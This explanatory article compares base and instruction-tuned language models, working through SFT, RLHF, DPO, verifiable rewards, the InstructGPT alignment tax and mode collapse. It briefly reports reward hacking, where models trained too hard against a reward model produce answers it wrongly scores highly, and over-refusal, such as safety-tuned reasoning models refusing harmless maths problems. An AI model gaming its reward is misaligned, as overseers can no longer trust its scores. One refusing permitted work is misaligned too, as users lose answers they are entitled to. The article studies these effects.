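# Base models and instruction-tuned models: what fine-tuning adds to a pretrained language model and what it removes

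## From predicting text to following instructions

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. An instruction-tuned model, or tuned model, is the same network after further training to answer requests in ways people prefer. The chatbots that most people know are tuned models. This further training, which developers call post-training, makes a model more useful, more reliable and in many respects safer. But tuned models also tend to give less varied answers than their base models, their confidence can become a worse guide to whether they are right, and they imitate fewer kinds of writer. Researchers disagree about how large these drawbacks are and how far developers could avoid them. Much of that disagreement concerns how each kind of training affects the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers, and a few lines of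 algebra can explain most of those effects.

### Next-token prediction

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it produces a probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The model's output distribution is the set of probabilities of all possible continuations.

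Pretraining adjusts the network to lower its loss, the average of −log p(next token) over trillions of tokens of text. A model could bring this loss to zero only by giving probability 1 to every token that actually came next, and real text is not that predictable. The best it can do is match frequencies. If half the documents that begin a certain way continue with the same text, the loss is lowest when the model gives that continuation a probability of one half. Matching frequencies is not always desirable. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, we might want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but we don't want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers.

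Nothing in this loss favours answering questions. A base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" may well reply that it is Paris, since many web pages follow a question with its answer. It may also continue with more questions, as in a quiz, such as "What is the capital of Germany? What is the capital of Italy?", an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Or it may treat the prompt as the middle of a web page and continue from there. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, a stray "search:" line and the calendar for 2009. Given the same opening, Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, also named Bush but stopped after two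 sentences about his terms in office.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call the next-token objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

A base model can perform tasks without further training if the prompt makes the wanted answer the likely continuation. After "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Peru:" the word "Lima" is much more likely than another question. This technique, called few-shot prompting, leaves the network's parameters unchanged, and the examples only narrow down what sort of document the model is continuing. Someone who wants a story about a wise frog can ask a tuned model for one, but with a base model it is more reliable to supply two finished frog stories and leave room for another, or to write the first line and let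 the model continue.

Prompting a base model to follow instructions takes some skill. To compare GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, fairly with their tuned models, two researchers on Ouyang's team each spent an hour looking for text that would get it to follow instructions, and the team kept the text that worked best.

### Supervised instruction tuning

The first stage of post-training keeps the objective of pretraining and changes the text. In supervised instruction tuning (SFT, for supervised fine-tuning), people or other models write answers y to requests x, and training minimises

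L(θ) = −E[ log p(y | x) ] = −E[ Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

where p is the model with parameters θ, yₜ is the t-th token of the answer, and E is the average over the dataset. The sum runs over the answer only. The model sees the tokens of the request, but engineers mask them out of the loss, so that it learns to write replies and not users' questions. Special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. One of them closes the reply, which is how a tuned model comes to stop.

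To see the change, Lambert suggests training a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on No Robots, a collection of about ten thousand human-written examples, and printing its replies to a fixed set of prompts every 50 steps. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed markers. A few hundred steps later it gives concise answers that end where they should. The individual updates are also small. OLMo 2's peak learning rate was 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT.

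Fine-tuning on demonstrations still minimizes a prediction loss, which is lowest when the model matches the distribution of the demonstrations. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) argues that imitation is therefore not inherently weak. What a model can learn from it depends on the demonstrations, which may come from people, a stronger model, or a search whose results a program has checked. I expect the variety of the model's answers to depend on them too. Forty different poems in reply to one request are evidence that many poems are acceptable, and a dataset with one answer per request, all in the same house style, contains no such evidence.

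### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Preference training relies on the fact that it is often easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write a good one. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a reward r that fits their choices. Their choices are usually assumed to follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the rewards are equal, labellers are equally likely to choose either answer, and if they differ by 2, labellers choose the answer with the higher reward about 88% of the time. Training the reward model lowers −log σ(r₁ − r₂) over the compared pairs, with answer 1 as the one the labeller chose. Ouyang's team had labellers rank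 between four and nine answers per prompt and used every pair in each ranking.

The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so as to

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, which in most recipes is the SFT model, not the base model. The expectation is over answers that π generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over those answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as π puts more probability on answers that π₀ would rarely give. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

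Ouyang's team added this KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, because a language model trained too hard against a reward model learns to produce answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Rafailov and colleagues give the same reason and add that the penalty helps keep answers diverse and stops the model from collapsing onto single high-reward ones. The InstructGPT models that Ouyang's team trained showed how much this training could improve usefulness, since labellers preferred even the smallest to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

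The problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible distribution is

q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The new probability q is proportional to the old probability π₀ times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r = β log(q/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals q. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s. People who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

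### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8. At β = 0.1, the three multipliers are e¹⁰, e¹² and e⁸. Multiplying each starting probability by its multiplier, then dividing by the sum of the three products, gives the probabilities in the last row below.

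| | A | B | C | Average reward | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.49 |
| Trained at β = 1 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 1.04 | 1.46 |
| Trained at β = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and for three answers its maximum is 1.58 bits, when all are equally likely. Training halves the entropy at β = 0.1 but barely changes it at β = 1.

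B's advantage over A was slight. On the Bradley–Terry assumption a reward gap of 0.2 means that labellers prefer B to A 55% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. Yet B goes from being 0.6 times as likely as A to being 4.4 times as likely. The formula that Li and Liu give for any two answers explains this:

log(q_B/q_A) = log(π₀_B/π₀_A) + (r_B − r_A)/β

The formula divides the reward gap by β and applies it on a logarithmic scale, so a modest difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) put it in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. With β as low as 0.001, the ideal solution puts nearly all the probability on a single answer. The formula also allows very rare answers to win. At β = 0.1, an answer that starts out 500,000 times less likely than its rival becomes about equally likely if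 its reward is 1.3 higher. Training may never reach this outcome, because the model has to produce the rare answer at least once before it can be rewarded.

If A and B have the same reward, the last term vanishes and their ratio stays at 5 to 3 for any β. So the objective alone does not force the model to settle on a single answer. Total collapse is not optimal in the original example either. A model that always gave B would get a reward of 1.2 and a penalty of 0.12, for a score of 1.08, while the mixture in the last row of the table scores 1.10.

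GX-Chen's team describe the method as designed to collapse in their paper's title, but they are talking about common settings, in which β is low, or in which many answers earn the same reward and the rare ones among them never become more likely relative to the common ones. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that the ideal solution cannot collapse, in the sense that every answer with some probability at the start keeps some at the end. However, the remaining probability can be tiny. In the example, C keeps a probability of about 0.01 at β = 0.1, and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ at β = 0.01.

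A real network may also be unable to represent the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case for rewards of 0 or 1. When β is small, any gain in the share of correct answers outweighs any increase in distance from the starting model. If the network cannot represent the ideal mixture but can repeat one correct answer, training drifts towards repetition. This prediction is qualitative, but it explains how a penalty meant to preserve variety can fail.

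### DPO and verifiable rewards

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov's team introduced in 2023, reaches for the same solution without a reward model or any reinforcement learning. It starts from the rearranged formula above, r = β log(q/π₀) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference the troublesome Z cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs of a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂:

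−log σ( β log[π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)] )

Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the model still ranks the pair in the wrong order. In the worked example, the first and last rows of the table give β log(q/π₀) values of about 0.10 for B and −0.10 for A, which recovers the original gap of 0.2. DPO is far simpler to run than RLHF, and many developers of open models adopted it. A known weakness is that the loss depends only on the margin between the two answers. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both often fall, with the rejected answer's falling faster. The lost probability must shift to other outputs, possibly to text that appears in neither answer.

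Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks the model's answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented post-training recipe, introduced the name and kept the RLHF objective. If a prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a few lines of code can find the final answer in the model's reply and compare it with 77. For a programming task, the checker runs the model's solution on test cases with known results. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model tries each problem several times, training makes the successful attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of passes over the same problems. This is the main method behind the "reasoning" models that appeared from late 2024 onwards, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

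When rewards are either 0 or 1, all correct answers score the same, so the ideal solution removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. If A and B are correct and C is not, training at β = 0.1 gives A a probability of 0.625, B 0.375 and C almost zero. *SAGE* (2026) concludes that a rare but valid line of reasoning benefits little from its reward, because the update multiplies a probability that was already tiny.

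Many reasoning runs drop the KL penalty altogether. Lambert's examples include Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1. The rationale is that a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, so the model can safely move further from its starting point. But without the penalty, β is zero and the formula no longer applies. A model that always gives the same correct answer gets the same reward as one that gives twenty different correct answers, so the objective gives no incentive to preserve variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that maximising expected reward itself creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only counteracts it.

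The Tülu 3 recipe used supervised tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3 followed roughly the same sequence, and its developers released checkpoints along the way. DeepSeek R1 instead alternated supervised and reinforcement learning stages, and by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and then merging their skills into one model. Post-training has grown quickly but has often used much less compute than pretraining. According to Lambert, the reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, while pretraining its base model took 2.8 million.

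### Temperature, and three ways to compare two models

Anyone who samples from a model can change its distribution without training it, usually by setting the temperature, T. The sampling program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Values below 1 increase the differences between likely and unlikely tokens, values above 1 reduce them, and close to zero the program picks the most likely token every time. The program does this one token at a time, so to apply it to the three-answer example, we treat each answer as a single token.

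At a temperature of 0.28, the starting model's probabilities become 0.83, 0.13 and 0.03. Their entropy is almost the same as that of the model trained at β = 0.1, but the two models behave quite differently. Lowering the temperature put more probability on A, which was already the most likely, and left the average reward at 1.02, whereas training moved the probability to B.

A higher temperature does not reverse the training either. At T = 2 the trained model gives A 0.30, B 0.63 and C 0.07. The output is more varied than before, but B still leads, because no positive temperature changes the order of the options. Training can change the order, but does not always do so. If labellers prefer whatever is already typical, so that reward rises linearly with the logarithm of the starting probability, the RLHF solution is the starting distribution raised to a power greater than 1, which has the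 same effect as lowering the temperature.

Findings about base and tuned models mostly concern one of three things, and a good result on one is little evidence about the others. The most familiar is the quality of a single answer, where the model trained at β = 0.1 is better, with an average reward of 1.16 against 1.02. Another is the spread of answers when many people send the same prompt, or one person sends it many times. Entropy has fallen by half, which hardly matters for an arithmetic problem but matters a good deal to someone who wants ten ideas for a story.

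We can also compare both models with what people write. Suppose people give answers A, B and C in proportions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, matching the starting model's probabilities. We can score each model by its pretraining loss in bits, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each person's answer. Lower is better. The starting model scores 1.49 and the trained model scores 2.65, mostly because the trained model gives a probability of 0.01 to C, which one person in five would write.

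## InstructGPT and the alignment tax

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT experiment set the pattern for much of the post-training that followed. Ouyang and colleagues took GPT-3 at three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) and trained each with supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. People liked the new models' answers far better than GPT-3's, but the models did worse on several standard language tests, a loss the team called an "alignment tax". Researchers have disagreed about the size of this tax ever since, partly because a model can score lower for different reasons. It may have lost an ability, worded its answers in a way the test doesn't credit, or declined to answer.

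### The experiment

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test that included spotting potentially harmful text. The contractors wrote example answers and later ranked answers the models produced. Most of the prompts came from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model learned from rankings on 33,000, and the reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 with no human labels.

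Customers mostly wanted the model to write. Text generation made up 46% of the prompts and brainstorming 11%, while classification and questions about a supplied passage together made up about 6%. Academic benchmarks of the time focused more on these last two tasks, because a program can easily grade a label or a short answer. So the tests that later showed an alignment tax covered a fairly small part of what customers did with the model.

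In the first stage of training, the supervised models began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, as measured by their next-token loss on unseen demonstrations. But human ratings kept improving with further passes, so the team made 16.

### What the labellers preferred

Labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT's answer to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a carefully chosen set of examples, so good prompting provided some of the benefit of training, but far from all of it. Labellers even preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3. Customers had written the test prompts for models like InstructGPT, which could have favoured the tuned models, but the results were much the same with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and with labellers who had produced none of the training data.

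InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising an article, it did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The safety results were more mixed. On prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt included an instruction to be respectful. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When the team asked for biased and offensive text, the 175B InstructGPT's average toxicity score was 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. Two tests of social bias showed no clear change. The models had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones. This is roughly what one would expect, since labellers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data.

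### The losses

The table gives scores for the 175B models on the four tests where the team reported losses. SQuAD and DROP contain questions about a passage, and the DROP questions often require counting or arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model chooses which of four endings best continues a text. The last test is translation from French to English. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contains no worked examples.

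| | GPT-3 | Supervised tuning only | RLHF | RLHF with PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
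| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Plain RLHF lowered scores by about 20 points on zero-shot SQuAD and 15 on translation. On HellaSwag, where the model only has to pick an ending, the score fell by about four points.

SQuAD and DROP use F1, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's reply. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A reply of exactly those words scores 1. The reply "People aged 25 to 44 came second" also contains all three reference words, but they are only three of its seven words, so its F1 is 2 × (3/7 × 1)/(3/7 + 1) = 0.6. The longer answer is just as correct, and many users would prefer it.

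The supervised model's DROP scores fit this explanation well. With no examples it lost 12 points against GPT-3. With a few examples, which show the model what sort of answer the test wants, it lost nothing. Whatever skill DROP measures must have survived supervised tuning. RLHF is a different matter, since the RLHF model stayed 7 points behind GPT-3 on DROP, 13 behind on translation and 18 behind on SQuAD even with examples. (The two models are not successive stages of one run. The RLHF model started from a separate supervised model with only two passes of training.)

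### PPO-ptx

The team's remedy was to keep doing some pretraining during RLHF. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, and "ptx" stands for the pretraining mix. The objective from the previous section gains a third term:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

where z is a piece of text drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data and γ = 27.8. The new term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. For every reinforcement learning episode the team added eight pretraining examples, which doubled the training time.

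PPO-ptx recovered the whole loss on few-shot SQuAD and about 70 to 75% of the loss on translation, and it surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag. The zero-shot DROP score rose only from 13.1 to 15.2, which makes sense if most of that loss came from the form of the answers. Labellers liked the PPO-ptx models about as much as the plain RLHF ones. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 75% to 69%, still far above GPT-3's 25%.

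The team also tested a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3B model, measuring divergence from GPT-3 itself. Even with β raised to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, the losses on SQuAD and DROP remained, and the reward dropped sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty is computed only on the model's answers to the training prompts. It does not directly constrain how the model handles other kinds of text, which random pretraining documents supply.

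### Two meanings of "alignment tax"

The term *alignment tax* is older than InstructGPT. Wiktionary traces it to a 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The EA Forum's page on the term lists a 2017 article in which Yudkowsky argued that aligning an advanced AI would add significant development time. In this broad sense, the tax is everything extra that an aligned system requires from its developer. LessWrong's page on the term includes lost performance as well as money. Christiano was interested in how to address the tax, either by persuading developers to accept it or by doing research to reduce it.

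Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced the narrow sense of "alignment tax", a drop in measured performance, to the language model literature in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They raised the concern that aligned models "may be weaker than raw or unaligned models" and tested it without using RLHF. Their main intervention was a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They also trained models to behave as if that prompt were always present, which they called context distillation.

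With the prompt, small models got worse at writing Python functions, while the 13B and 52B models got better. On Lambada, where models predict the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size. However, trivial changes to the format of the Lambada questions changed the scores much more than the prompt did, which should have warned everyone who measured alignment taxes afterwards. Askell and colleagues also noted that heavier interventions might well reduce performance more.

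The InstructGPT team used the phrase in both senses. Reinforcement learning for the 175B model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, so the compute tax was under 2%. The team cared about benchmark losses because people would have an incentive to use unaligned models if aligned ones were worse at things they wanted, a concern that belongs to the broad sense. Since PPO-ptx removed most of the losses, Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF a low-tax technique.

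The term "alignment tax" has continued to spread. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) uses it for the loss of variety in a tuned model's answers, which PPO-ptx does not measure.

### A tax or a bonus?

About a month after InstructGPT, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported nearly the opposite result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and averaged their scores on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. RLHF badly hurt the small models. At 13B and 52B it improved zero-shot scores and left few-shot scores about the same, which the team called an "alignment bonus". They also applied RLHF to models already specialised in Python, using feedback data with almost no code, and the large ones got better at programming.

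Model size can't explain why RLHF helped at 52B and hurt at 175B. The two papers mostly used different tests, and many of Bai's were multiple choice, where wordiness doesn't lower the score. At the larger sizes, Bai's models improved on every test except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The results do conflict on HellaSwag, which appears in both papers, though InstructGPT's drop was small. The training also differed, since Anthropic had no separate stage of supervised tuning on human demonstrations.

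There is as much reason to doubt the bonus as the tax. It appeared when the prompt had no examples and disappeared when it had some, so much of it probably came from the model being better at identifying the task. On the programming test, giving the base code model a suitable prompt worked slightly better than RLHF. Bai and colleagues also qualify the finding about small models, because all the feedback came from conversations with 52B models and may have suited models of that size best.

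Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, treated the tax as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. They tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations, then repeatedly trained it on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest out of 32 samples. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Performance on common sense questions improved for a while before it declined too. They compared these results with the model after supervised tuning, so their figures exclude any loss from that stage.

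Of the remedies they tried, the best was almost embarrassingly simple. Take the parameters before RLHF, θ₀, and after it, θ, and use a weighted average of the two:

(1 − α) θ₀ + α θ

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which by this formula puts four fifths of the weight on the earlier model. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than a KL penalty did. On common sense and translation tasks, it also beat mixing in pretraining data, though not on reading comprehension. They suggest that the mixed-in text, about 0.03% of the pretraining data, was too small a sample to protect every ability.

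A refined version splits the network's layers into three blocks and chooses a ratio for each. Applied to Zephyr-7B-β, a model tuned with DPO, it raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. The gains are small, and the method did not eliminate the tax. It is also unclear whether the method restored forgotten skills or undid a change in answer style, because moving the parameters back towards θ₀ should do either equally well, and the reading and translation scores are sensitive to both.

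These models date from 2020 to 2023. Developers now use far more data and computing power in post-training, and they aim much of it directly at the abilities that benchmarks test.

### Base and tuned models compared again

Newer comparisons suggest that the alignment tax varies considerably between model families. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compared the specialist knowledge of six base models with that of their chat versions and found that the base models generally did better. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B scored lower in every field after tuning, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 1.5B lost little and occasionally improved. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports scores for several preference training methods applied to the same starting models. On two 3B models, nearly every method raised or lowered the average score by less than 0.3 points.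 The exception was an ORPO run that lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score from 6.33 to 2.12. Since ORPO barely affected the other model, a drop this large looks more like a failed training run than an alignment tax.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, January 2026) compares eight base models with their tuned versions, from Qwen3 0.6B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. It measures pass@20, the share of problems for which at least one of 20 attempts is correct. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the larger base models scored slightly higher than their tuned versions when the prompt included eight worked examples. Kimi K2, for instance, scored 97.9% as a base model and 95.8% after tuning. Without the examples, the gap grew to 31 points for Kimi K2 and 33 for Llama 3 70B.

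Tuning is unlikely to have removed that much arithmetic ability. The tuned Kimi K2 scored about 68% on school problems without examples, but 94% on Math-500, which consists of much harder competition problems. The prompt, the form of the answers or the grading must explain most of the gap.

The gap between the base and tuned models on Math-500 depended on the grader. The Qwen3 14B base model scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned one with a standard grader, but only 0.8 points higher with Math-Verify. For Kimi K2, the two graders gave opposite rankings of the base and tuned versions.

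The sampling method is a bigger problem. Munjal and colleagues forced each of a base model's attempts to begin with a different token and then always took the most likely continuation, but for tuned models they just sampled repeatedly. Pass@20 rewards variety, since 20 different approaches are more likely to include a correct one than 20 versions of the same approach. This favored the base models, because their method guaranteed some variety and the tuned models, whose answers tend to be alike anyway, had no such guarantee. Munjal and colleagues left identical sampling for future work. Until someone does that, their results show that a base model with forced variety can match or beat a tuned model with ordinary sampling, but they don't measure the alignment tax.

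They also tested medical calculations with MedCalc, a benchmark of clinical formulas and scores. Without examples, the base model was ahead in six of the eight pairs, and DeepSeek V3.1 was one of the two exceptions. Two of those six results are doubtful because the scores for the SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B base models are identical to the second decimal place in six of seven categories, which is almost certainly a mistake in the table. Excluding those two pairs, the base model was ahead in four of six, with the same difference in sampling.

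This objection does not weaken the Math-500 results, where tuning improved small models despite the handicap in sampling. Llama 3 3B rose from 29% to 67% and SmolLM 3B from 72% to 86%. Tuning made little difference at 70B and above. This is the reverse of the 2022 pattern, in which tuning made small models worse and large ones better. Small models now probably learn a lot from the worked mathematics in their post-training data, whereas the InstructGPT and Anthropic feedback mostly taught models how to behave.

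### The safety tax on reasoning models

Since 2025, much of the argument has shifted to one part of post-training, teaching reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a tuned Qwen model, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they made, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning. They tested reasoning on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and safety on 1,000 harmful questions.

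| | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned Qwen model, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The second row shows a tax in the other direction, on safety, since reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. DirectRefusal then removed almost all of them, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain harmed reasoning less but also removed fewer harmful answers. The SafeChain paper had reported improved reasoning on some benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues found a loss on all three of theirs.

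In two other models, the loss in reasoning did not match the gain in safety. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on the science questions after SafeChain training and became no safer. A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point, and its share of harmful answers fell modestly, from 51% to 42%. Another DeepSeek model wrote the reasoning in SafeChain, and Huang's team suspect that training does less damage when the examples resemble what the model would have written itself.

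Later work has taken up that idea. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several remedies, including freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. It also cites a 2025 finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better trade-off. That finding seems to contradict the DirectRefusal result, but the real problem with DirectRefusal may have been that it repeated the same short thought a thousand times.

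Whether the alignment tax is avoidable depends partly on how it is defined. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as an inevitable loss and reports that known remedies still leave a slight one. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, so it can be zero. The second definition is better because it allows experiments to test whether the tax is avoidable. *SAVeR²* proposes replacing most of the imitation training with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, using examples of moderate difficulty.

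These experiments compare one tuned model with another, so they don't measure what a base model loses when it is tuned into an assistant. They do show how much the choice of data matters. A thousand examples were enough to halve a model's reasoning score, while a different thousand lowered it by 7 points.

### Forgetting, format or refusal

A change of format is the easiest of the three to detect, because one can change the test and leave the model alone. If worked examples or a more tolerant grader bring the score back, the model never lost the ability. Sometimes the test has to be rewritten. Bai and colleagues tried to measure gender bias from the words that models use to complete sentences like "The CEO was a". Their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as ordinary language models to continue with a gendered word, so the measurement would have been mostly noise. With a reworded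 sentence, the large RLHF models showed much the same biases as the underlying models.

Forgetting is harder to establish, since no one can try every possible prompt. The best candidates among the InstructGPT results are SQuAD and translation after plain RLHF, where large losses remained even when the prompt included examples. Their recovery under PPO-ptx is weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems, because the pretraining text may have refreshed the model's French or only its habit of continuing a document in the expected style. The translation score counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, so a free translation can score as badly as a wrong one. Asking bilingual readers to compare the translations would settle whether their quality fell.

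Evaluations should count refusals and evasions separately. One version of TruthfulQA instructed models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain of the answer. The 175B RLHF model gave true answers 88% of the time, but only 38% of its answers were both true and informative, so about half were truthful non-answers. For GPT-3, that share was about a third. Only some of this caution is welcome. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that they caused this hedging by telling labellers to reward humility.

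Whether a refusal counts as a loss depends on the request. One of the questions that Huang and colleagues treat as harmful asks for the Spanish equivalent of the f-word, and a translator would want an answer. But nothing in a mathematics competition is harmful, so refusing a problem there is a failure. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model refused such problems, stopped thinking too soon, or reasoned at length and got them wrong. One would have to read the answers to find out which of these DirectRefusal caused.

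## Random numbers, games and poems: from text-davinci-002 to Llama 3.1

If a thousand people ask a model for a random number between 0 and 100, the answers should cover the whole range, and if they ask for a poem about coffee, the poems should vary. Tuned models are often worse than their base models at such tasks. The first well-known evidence came from a blog post that attributed the problem to the wrong training method. Better evidence came later, when researchers tested open models whose training they knew.

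### A favourite number

In November 2022 a researcher who writes as janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a set of observations about davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, and text-davinci-002, a tuned model. (OpenAI had probably built text-davinci-002 on a later base model, code-davinci-002, but janus found that both base models predicted random numbers similarly.) The prompt contained a request for a random integer between 0 and 100 and the beginning of a reply, so that the next token would be the number. The base model spread its guesses fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while the tuned model strongly preferred 97.

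With other wordings, the most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to 70%. An even spread would give each number about 1%. People are bad at choosing numbers at random, so a model that predicts a person's reply should be uneven too. To rule out this explanation, janus rewrote the prompt so that the speaker only reported the roll of a fair die. The tuned model's probabilities were still uneven, with the highest number now the most likely.

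One prompt, written to look like a Python session calling a random number function, did produce a fairly flat distribution from text-davinci-002, flatter than davinci's. The same code inside a chat worked much less well. So tuning had not destroyed the model's ability to spread its guesses, but the model rarely did so when the prompt looked like a request to an assistant.

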